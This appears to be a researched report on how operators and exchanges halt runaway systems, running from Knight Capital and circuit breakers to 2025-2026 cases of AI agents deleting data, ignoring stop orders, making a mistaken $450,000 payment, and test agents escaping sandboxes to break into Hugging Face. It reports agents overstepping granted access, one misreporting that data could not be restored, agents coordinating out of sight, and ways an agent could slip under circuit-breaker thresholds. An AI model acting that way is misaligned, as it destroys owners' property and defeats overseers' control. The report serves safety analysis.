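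Knight's managers knew that something was wrong by about 9:35 at the latest, so faster detection after the opening could have saved at most about $51 million. The firm lost some $400 million over the other 40 minutes, while staff decided what to do and tried to make it work. The time spent deciding is hard to separate from the time spent acting, because the technicians were trying out repairs throughout. They were trying to diagnose the fault, although disconnecting the router did not require knowing why it was malfunctioning.

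The controls that might have contained the loss affect different parts of the formula. In *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago suggested four: a cap on how fast a firm can send orders, limits on its position during the day, limits on its losses, and a kill switch. The cap lowers the rate of loss. If software enforces them, the limits on positions and losses can remove most of the time spent detecting and deciding, because somebody has already decided what triggers a stop. A kill switch shortens only the last step, stopping the program, so it would have helped Knight only once somebody was ready to press it.

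A trading firm's monitor is safer outside the system it watches, just as a kill switch is safer outside the AI agent it stops. Michael Chin made the argument about monitors to Flanagan (2012), in *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight*. His company, Mantara, sold kill switches, but the delays in Knight's position monitor, PMON, on the morning of 1 August support his argument.

### A firm with every reason to stop

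The staff may have hesitated because stopping can be expensive. They did not know which program was at fault, so the surest course was to disconnect the whole firm from the market, including the systems that were working. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) lists revenue of $638 million for the first half of 2012, or about $5 million per trading day. A full day offline would therefore have cost about as much in revenue as the faulty router lost in 30 seconds. Customers might also have taken their orders elsewhere, but three large ones, TD Ameritrade, Scottrade and E*Trade, did that anyway after the incident.

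Continuing to trade nearly destroyed Knight. The firm lost more that morning than the $365 million in cash it had at the end of June. Its net income for the first half of the year was $36 million, and at that rate it would have needed more than six years to earn back the loss. The share price fell from $10.33 the day before the incident to $2.58 the day after, according to Bloomberg News and The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), whose headline gives Knight's first estimate of the loss. On 6 August, a group of investors rescued Knight with $400 million in exchange for most of the company.

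The incident tested an operator's ability to correct an error under favourable conditions. The router did not evade anyone or copy itself elsewhere. The people in charge had the authority to stop it and stood to lose their company if they failed. They could also follow the damage in dollars on a screen, however imperfectly, which the operator of an agent that is deleting files or leaking data may not be able to do. These advantages were not enough because Knight had not decided beforehand what should trigger a halt, who should order it, or how to carry it out.

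Incentives are weaker before anything has gone wrong. Checking an order before sending it takes time, and the Chicago Fed found that, among the firms it interviewed that built their own trading systems, most ran fewer checks on some strategies to make them faster. The SEC did not accuse Knight of leaving out checks for speed. But if competition affects whether firms stop a faulty program, it probably does so mainly when they decide which safeguards to build, and much less once they can see they are losing money.

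Knight had also had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend disaster drill to generate prices on the Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight improved the controls on that system and added an item to the drill's checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

Such failures were common. The Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 people across the industry and found that two-thirds of the trading firms and all of the exchanges in its study had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm. At one firm, someone fixing the cause of the first incident introduced a bug that led to a second, much as Knight's technicians made their problem worse.

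### The market access rule

Knight was already legally required to have the kind of control that would have stopped the router. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and its main requirements took effect in July 2011. The rule applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for customers or for themselves. The SEC regards these firms as gatekeepers because an order that gets past them goes straight into the market.

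The rule requires checks before an order leaves the firm. A broker must set credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed them. It must also have controls to block erroneous orders, including those with an out-of-range price or size and those that look like duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

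Under the SEC's rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. In the terms used for AI agents, the rule places both the authority and the capacity to stop with the operator.

The Chicago Fed's interviews give a practical reason for this. Some brokers relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which did not necessarily catch every erroneous order before it went through. One exchange said it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply, but not one that built up a position slowly. A firm that trades on several exchanges may also have a total exposure that no single exchange can see. The broker is better placed to add up that exposure, although some brokers could not do so either.

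Most of Knight's checks came before its router, SMARS, but the fault arose inside the router. One control required an order's price to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the opening for the day's first auction. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it, which would have revealed thousands of child orders for every parent.

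Knight had concluded from its own review that it complied with the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or whether PMON could prevent an order from going out. This kind of review can detect broken controls but does not show whether any are missing. The annual certificate that the chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake but still counted it as a violation.

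In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The router had lost about $12 million every 70 seconds, so the penalty probably gave Knight little additional reason to prevent another such incident. It may have mattered more to other brokers, who learned from the case what the SEC expected of them.

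FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms' recurring failings, including setting unreasonable limits and letting an exchange set the limits on its own. A broker with exclusive control of its checks cannot hand over that responsibility, but its own mistake can disable the checks the rule relies on. The Chicago Fed therefore recommended controls at every stage of a trade, including at the exchange, so that no firm has to rely solely on another's controls.

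## Exchanges that halt everyone: circuit breakers from 2010 to AI trading

An exchange can stop a trading program without the owner's cooperation, because every order has to pass through the exchange's computers before it becomes a trade. It can also halt trading for everyone at once. It usually does not know who is at fault, but most of its tools work without that information.

### Five seconds in Chicago

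On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on news of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., in what became known as the flash crash, they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The heaviest early selling was in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) and follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

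CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and stock-market regulators, singled out one trader that sold E-mini contracts from about 2:32 to 2:51, made up 9% of the volume on average, and kept selling as the price recovered. The agencies' final report that September explained that a fund company was selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through a program that matched its sales to 9% of the previous minute's volume, whatever the price. Unlike Knight's router, the program was following its owner's instructions when it sold faster in response to the rise in volume, which came from high-speed trading firms passing contracts back and forth among themselves.

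At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, without anyone at CME having to notice a problem or decide to act. The trigger was a calculation about stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. If the contract trades at 1,060 points and such orders are waiting at 1,059, 1,057 and 1,055, the first sale can push the price down to the second order, and the second sale can push it to the third. When the software calculates that this chain would move the price down more than six points, a little over half a percent at that day's prices, it pauses trading instead of executing the orders.

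According to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none of them. The E-mini had just reached its lowest price of the day, and it rose when trading resumed.

One recovery does not prove that the pause caused it, since buyers might have returned at that price anyway. But CME's mechanism targeted the right problem, a chain reaction among automatic orders, and gave people and programs time to offer to buy. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the two regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, though some members worried that five seconds would be too short after major news.

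### Why shares went on falling

The pause applied only to CME's futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, which the final report attributed largely to the withdrawal of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. Their systems had paused automatically because prices were moving abnormally, and staff wanted to check their data and exposure before trading again. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together their withdrawal removed most of the buyers.

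Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", bids as low as a penny that firms posted only to meet a formal duty to quote a price. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but some of the rest traded at one cent. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* noted that exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades.

The stock exchanges had no common way of slowing trading. The New York Stock Exchange could briefly slow trading in a volatile share, but rival exchanges kept trading it at full speed. Euromoney's *FX comment* pointed out that such a slowdown might work if a share traded in only one place, which was no longer true. The preliminary report recorded the suspicion that the slowdowns had sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, and the opposite view that they had attracted buyers and softened the fall. The final report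 did not find that the slowdowns were a dominant cause of the fall.

An exchange could also stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to answer. Two exchanges had done this to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for exchange-traded funds, shortly before 2:40. These funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like a single share, made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more.

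A circuit breaker covering the whole stock market existed but was not triggered. The SEC lists its lowest threshold at the time as a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Dow fell by only a little over 9% at its worst.

### Who sets the limits

The exchanges first responded by halting trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. But a single trade at a mistaken price could trigger the halt, which came too late to stop the trade itself. The replacement system, "limit up-limit down", blocks such trades before they happen. For most large companies' shares, software sets a band 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes, and no exchange may execute a trade outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share must pause trading for five minutes.

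In 2013 the exchanges also lowered the thresholds for the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is nearly the end of the day. At 20% the market closes until the next day. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the same three levels for its index futures, so a steep fall should no longer halt futures while shares go on trading. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists only five days on which the market-wide breaker was triggered, one in 1997 and four in March 2020.

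Unlike a market-wide circuit breaker, a kill switch for a single broker lets its competitors keep trading. At an SEC meeting two months after Knight's losses, Lou Pastina of the NYSE suggested that an exchange could halt a broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold (Flanagan, 2012, *SEC Addresses Market Technology After Knight Debacle*). The controls the NYSE later adopted leave more to the broker. The broker, or the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, sets the limits and decides whether a breach sends only a warning, blocks new orders, or also cancels existing ones. Either can also tell the exchange to cut the broker off. EU rules in force since 2018 give trading venues a larger role. A venue must be able to cancel a member's waiting orders when the member cannot do so itself, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended the member.

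| Tool | Trigger | Who sets the threshold | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME's pause | Price would move too far, too fast | CME | No |
| Market-wide breaker | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | No |
| Daytime band for one share | Price stays at the edge for 15 seconds | Exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | Rarely |
| Overnight band for one share | Price reaches a band of at least 20% | Exchanges jointly, with SEC approval | Yes, for a halt |
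| NYSE kill switch for one broker | Broker passes a limit, or somebody orders a stop | Broker or its clearing firm | Sometimes |

The NYSE kill switch gives the exchange the ability to stop a broker but leaves much of the authority with the broker. A firm that sets its limits too high can still repeat Knight's mistake. The other tools in the table give firms no control over the threshold on the trading day.

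SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the overnight bands in August, in time for longer trading hours. Major US exchanges planned to start those hours on 6 December, mostly to serve overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $100 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $95, nobody may trade it overnight below $76 (20% under the lower price) or above $120 (20% over the higher one).

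At night, trading continues when a price reaches the edge of its band unless someone at the listing exchange decides that a halt is warranted, for example because orders keep arriving outside the band. A share halted this way stays halted until the session ends. This caution is understandable when few people are trading and a price may jump for harmless reasons, but it brings back the human delay that the daytime system removed.

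### Halts that made things worse

On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a plunge in Chinese shares. An SEC staff study counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. Most of the halts were in funds. Dealers usually value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds, and protect themselves by trading those shares. That morning many of the shares had not opened or were themselves paused, so dealers withdrew or offered very low prices. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

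The halts therefore spread the confusion they were supposed to contain. Some funds reopened at a poor price, hit a new band almost immediately and halted again. In 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that trading elsewhere could not resume until the listing exchange had reopened the security, and gave that exchange more time to find a price at which buyers and sellers would trade. The exchanges argued, in their submission on the overnight bands to the LULD Plan (the joint rulebook), that price bands had reduced the harm from sudden moves and mistaken trades. They have an interest in saying so, but the 2015 problems came mostly from how trading restarted.

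China's experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new market-wide breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rules, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached both again less than half an hour after the market opened. Regulators withdrew the breaker that evening.

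The likely weakness was the gap of two percentage points between the thresholds. After the first halt, a further fall of that size would end trading for the day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models this effect. In the model, investors who would normally reduce their holdings gradually as prices fall cannot do so during a halt, so they sell beforehand, which makes the halt more likely.

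Evidence from real markets is mixed. In Taiwan, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices accelerated as they rose towards a daily limit, but found only weak signs of this when prices fell. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where hitting a limit led to a short auction. A US industry working group did not find one in the March 2020 halts either, though its members included the exchanges that run the breaker. These results fit with China's if the danger depends on what traders expect to happen once the threshold is reached, since they have much more reason to rush to trade before a market closure than before a delay of a few minutes.

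### The Bank of England and AI traders

Whether this evidence carries over to AI agents depends on how similarly they behave. In her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She was concerned that agents might respond in the same way to the same prompts or events and so deepen a fall in prices, and that their objectives might drift from those their firms had set.

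Breeden suggested exploring, among other things, whether markets need guardrails similar to kill switches or circuit breakers. If malfunctioning AI models set off a crash, these would restrict or halt trading across the whole market. Another option was to write public-policy aims into the agents' objectives, which would be closer to a model-level stop. Breeden thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to approve everything an agent does. Breeden did not propose a threshold for a halt or say who would order one.

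A breaker triggered by falling prices would already do much of this job, and nobody would have to establish that AI was responsible. A breaker meant only for faulty AI would have to distinguish that model's orders from everyone else's within seconds, and Knight's own staff could not find their faulty program in half an hour. It may be more useful to ask whether the current thresholds and pauses suit a market in which agents do most of the trading. If many agents run on the same few models, they might all try to sell at the same moment to get ahead of a halt, which could make the magnet effect stronger than any measured so far.

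The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to place agents built on language models in a simulated market and see which design features make them herd. This should show how such agents can behave, but a simulated crash lacks the real losses and unexpected news that test a circuit breaker.

The Bank's tone on AI has sharpened over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that it saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In September, the governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch without waiting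 for regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). By October, the Bank was considering a stress test of how AI affects the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might interact (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

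### What an exchange does not need to know, and what it cannot see

Exchange halts hold up well against error because their triggers are simple. The software does not have to determine whether a bug, a frightened fund manager or a misaligned agent caused a fall. A mistaken halt usually does little harm because a market has a natural safe state, in which unfilled orders change nobody's holdings and their owners can withdraw them. The events of August 2015 showed that exchanges need to take as much care in restarting trading as in halting it.

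Competition weakens these halts less than it weakens a firm's decision to stop its own trading program. A firm that stops alone misses trades its rivals can still make, whereas a breaker that stops the market stops the rivals too. The joint rules also bind the exchanges, so none of them can attract business by letting a share trade outside its band.

Competition still influences the rules. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026) explains that Nasdaq extended its hours from 16 to 23 a day partly to compete with digital-asset platforms that never close. The exchanges chose 20% for the overnight bands because private overnight platforms already used it. That made the change easy for traders, but it also meant that existing practice determined how much protection the new session would have.

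A misaligned agent would find it hard to interfere with a breaker that runs on the exchange's computers. Avoiding the trigger might be easier, since the thresholds are public. It could trade just inside a price band, or spread its orders over several brokers so that no single broker's limit trips.

Trading agents could also do harm without moving prices abruptly. Jonathan Hall warned in 2024 that they might collude in ways that escape detection (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*), and he raised collusion again in November 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Agents that avoided undercutting one another could overcharge investors for years without triggering a breaker designed to respond to sudden price moves. Even the selling program in the flash crash might not have stood out in advance, because the same trader and others had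 carried out hedges of similar size before, according to the preliminary report.

Finally, a halt applies only to the venues that have agreed to it. US share exchanges now stop together, and the overnight bands extend their common limits to hours when the exchanges used to be closed. But an agent cut off from them may still be able to trade on a foreign exchange or a digital-asset platform, or send money directly over a blockchain, where no venue can halt the transfer.

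## Agents that outran their owners: deleted data and mistaken payments

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent digital tokens worth roughly $450,000 over a blockchain to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Its owner had the right to stop it but found out only after the tokens had gone. Three other owners had similar trouble in 2025 and 2026 with agents that deleted data.

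### A payment nobody could recall

Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, built an agent called Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model run commands and use its owner's accounts. Pash gave the agent a social media account and a wallet with $50,000 in it, and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Strangers then created a token named after Lobstar Wilde and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged online.

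In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, traced the error to a software crash that forced a new session. The agent could read its old conversations and picked up the habit of giving tokens away from them, but it missed that it already owned about 52 million tokens. When the stranger asked for help with an uncle's tetanus treatment, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million for the new purchase and sent them.

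No bank could hold or reverse the transfer, and Pash could not have revoked the agent's access to the wallet either. Anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend from it, and no company can cancel the key because no company issues it. An owner who distrusts the agent has to move the money to another wallet before the agent spends it.

The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. That was less than a tenth of their market value, probably because too few people wanted to buy so many at once. The agent put the loss at about $250,000.

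### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When a credential did not work, the agent found another in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's cloud host. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request, and that Railway required no confirmation.

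Nobody tried to stop the agent, because the damage was complete before anyone knew about it. In Knight Capital's case, by contrast, most of the loss came while people were deciding what to do. Other agents have been nearly as fast. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to react would lose more than 4,600 files.

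Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The recent backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, so PocketOS used a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had kept separate off-site backups. Most of the harm to PocketOS's customers therefore came from the wait between Friday and Sunday, and a faster response from Railway would have prevented much of it.

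Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, explained that when a person deleted a volume through the company's website, the deletion waited 48 hours and the customer could undo it. When a program sent the order directly, as the agent did, Railway deleted the volume at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

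PocketOS and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's set-up steps did not make the choice obvious and made the broadest token the easiest to create. Either way, PocketOS had left the token in a file without knowing that it gave access to the company's live data.

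### What happens to a typed "stop"

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had more time than Crane. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting anyway, and carried on when she told it to stop. She was away from the computer and had only her phone. A screenshot that Willison (2026) described shows that at 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03.

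Yue ran to the Mac mini, the small computer that hosted the agent, and shut the program down. By then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). She may well have been able to recover many of them, since one of the agent's commands was labelled as moving old mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

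Yue's first instruction, to wait, had failed because the program left it out when summarizing the conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation outgrows the limit, the program replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction.

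The later messages Yue sent from her phone had to pass through several steps before they could stop the agent. The program first has to pass the message to the model, and some programs hold new messages until the current piece of work ends. The model then reads it along with the original task, earlier messages and recent command results, and its next output may be a halt or another deletion. Meanwhile, any command already running continues. One of the agent's commands carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a command that contains a loop can keep deleting without further output from the model. It is unclear which of these steps failed for Yue, so her case is weak evidence that the model resisted stopping as some models did in the laboratory.

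An agent's reply that it will stop is weak evidence that it will. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, a June 2026 experiment in which researchers sent halt orders to agents checking a server, scored what the agents said separately from whether they stopped. It counted an agent as stopped only if the agent issued no further commands, whether or not it mentioned the order. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

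In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts both the agent and the apps it makes. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but it deleted the live database, with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. The order existed only as text for the model to read, and SaaStr later wrote that Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze.

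The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. He tried anyway and recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently, so owners should check recovery options with a source other than the agent.

Revoking a credential blocks an agent's commands at the service that receives them. If Yue had withdrawn the agent's access in her Google account settings, which she might have been able to do from her phone, Google's servers would have refused the delete commands even if the model had kept writing them and the program had kept sending them. This works whether or not the model has read the order to stop, understood it or given it enough weight. Some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether the owner has revoked it, so the cut-off can take a few minutes.

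Several companies now sell this as a product. Axios describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials behind a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an on-stage demonstration of another by ServiceNow, a business software company. An alert flagged a simulated attack, an executive pressed a button, and the software revoked the agent's permissions. Yue could have used such a button during those three minutes. PocketOS probably could not have, since someone would have had to understand an alert and react within nine seconds. Crane would also have had to revoke the right credential, and the agent was using one that nobody had meant to give it.

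### Helpers and scheduled jobs

The invoice agent's helpers can keep paying after the main agent stops, because each runs as a separate program. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* states that "killing the parent does not recall the children." If the agent has scheduled a job to retry failed payments at 2 a.m., the computer's scheduler will also start that job on time, even if the agent no longer exists.

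Even with a single agent on one computer, stopping the agent can leave a command running. The operating system starts a new process for the command, and that process does not necessarily end when the agent's own process does. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a technical guide to the programs that run agents, recommends killing the whole group of processes together. After the program accepts an instruction to stop, it should start no more tools, send the model no more requests, withdraw any open requests for approval and stop the helpers. The guide also describes a run that left its command going because the kill signal arrived during start-up, before the program was ready to handle it.

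The remedy is to record everything an agent starts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process an agent has started or delegated, and for a way to resume the work safely if the stop was a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that interrupting any agent also interrupt its helpers, and that each helper have narrower permissions than the agent that created it. It also proposes checking authority again at every sensitive action, so that a helper fails the next check if the agent that created it has lost its authority. Scheduled jobs need the same treatment, but they are easy to forget because nothing is running when the owner looks.

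### Controls that work without a person watching

Owners often notice too late, so controls set up beforehand are more useful. Narrow permissions limit what a credential can do. A cap limits how much an agent can spend, or how many actions it can take in a given time. Delayed deletion keeps data recoverable for a while after the order to delete it. An approval step holds an action until a person agrees, so nothing happens if nobody answers. Different controls would have changed how the four incidents went.

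| Incident | Narrow permissions | Cap on spending or actions | Delay before the effect is final | Approval enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | A wallet with only a few hundred dollars in it would have limited the loss | A limit of $500 per transfer would have blocked the payment | Would have helped, but ordinary blockchain transfers offer none | Would have helped if Pash had noticed the amount |
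| PocketOS | A token for web addresses alone could not have deleted the data | No help, since one request did all the damage | Crane would have had 48 hours and needed ten minutes | Would have helped if the request had named the live database |
| Yue's inbox | Read-only access was enough for making suggestions | A limit on deletions per hour would have saved most of the mail | The trash probably did this | Would have replaced the instruction that compaction lost |
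| Replit | An agent without access to live data could not have deleted it | Probably little help | Would have made recovery simpler | Would have enforced the freeze |

Narrow permissions work best across the four, and they would probably also restrain an agent that was working against its owner, unless it found a broader credential as the PocketOS agent did. Replit chose this remedy. Its chief executive announced within days that the company would separate development databases from live ones, and Replit now connects its agent's sessions to the development copy. Customers can also restore a live database to a point up to 7 or 28 days earlier, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

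A control has to sit where the agent cannot skip it. Yue's agent had an approval rule, Lemkin's had a freeze and Pash's had an instruction to make no mistakes, but all three were text instructions that the model could skip. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Approval also depends on what the person sees. The PocketOS agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a hurried engineer might have approved it. Crane wants approvers to be required to type the volume's name.

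Backups also need to be out of the agent's reach. In November 2026, Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. Baude recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions that the agent could not reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). A month earlier, an agent reportedly deleted the finished season of a Swedish television series. The backup failed, and the makers had to recut the season from the raw footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI.

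In several of these cases the owner had the authority to stop the agent, but another company had the means to repair the damage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that repair to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the firm using the agent, the platform provider or both. In the PocketOS case, the companies responsible would have included Railway. Crane complained that Railway had published no commitment on how quickly it would recover a customer's data.

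### Why owners loosen the controls

Controls use up some of the time that agents save. If the invoice agent pays 300 suppliers a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to approve each payment, the approvals take two and a half hours, and the clerk may stop checking the payments carefully. If only payments above $5,000 need approval, and there are ten of those, the clerk spends five minutes. The firm then needs a daily limit on the total, because the agent could otherwise split one large payment into several small ones.

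Narrow permissions have a less visible drawback. An agent that lacks access to something it needs has to wait for its owner, and an owner who wanted to leave it working overnight will be tempted to give it a broader credential. The PocketOS incident began with this kind of obstacle. Delayed deletion has smaller drawbacks, mainly storage costs and some inconvenience for programs that expect data to disappear at once. Railway adopted it within days, so expense was probably not why it hadn't done so earlier.

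Some owners loosen the controls because they find restricted agents dull. Pash kept Lobstar Wilde away from money and strangers for weeks before deciding that "harmless is boring". The publicity from the mistake that followed increased trading in the token. The agent collected fees on every trade, and within days its wallet held more than $300,000. Crane's losses were more ordinary, but he told Leib he would keep using AI every day.

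The companies that could impose stricter limits on agents often do not pay for the agents' mistakes. Finder reviewed the terms of five investment platforms that let customers' AI agents trade, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of a bad trade with the customer. Robinhood confines the agent to a separately funded account, and Coinbase lets customers cap the agent's capital and trade size. Customers set those caps themselves, so they can raise them if they find them inconvenient.

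## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an operator that did not stop its agents

OpenAI had two weeks' warning, far more than the nine seconds Crane had to save PocketOS's data. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity by agents in a hacking test, but the staff let the test continue. On 11 July, agents in later runs of the same test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Hugging Face shut the agents out two days later without knowing whose they were. OpenAI began stopping the agents on 19 July and publicly confirmed its role on 21 July.

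OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, examines what the agents did and why. For the investigation, two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

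### A message board for agents

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests like this to decide which safeguards it needs. It turns off the filters that normally block hacking, since they would hide what the model can do. To contain the agents, OpenAI ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet connection.

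The sandboxes shared an internal server that agents could download software packages from. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they could now share what they had learned through notes that remained after the agents that wrote them had finished.

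### Three warnings and a restart

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble on three occasions before the alert that finally led them to stop the runs.

| Date | What staff found | What they did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI reports no stop | Took administrator control of the package server on 26 June |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the run need not stop | Overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July |
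| 5 July | An administrator-level break-in on the server | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July | Reached the internet again on 8 July and entered Hugging Face on 11 July |
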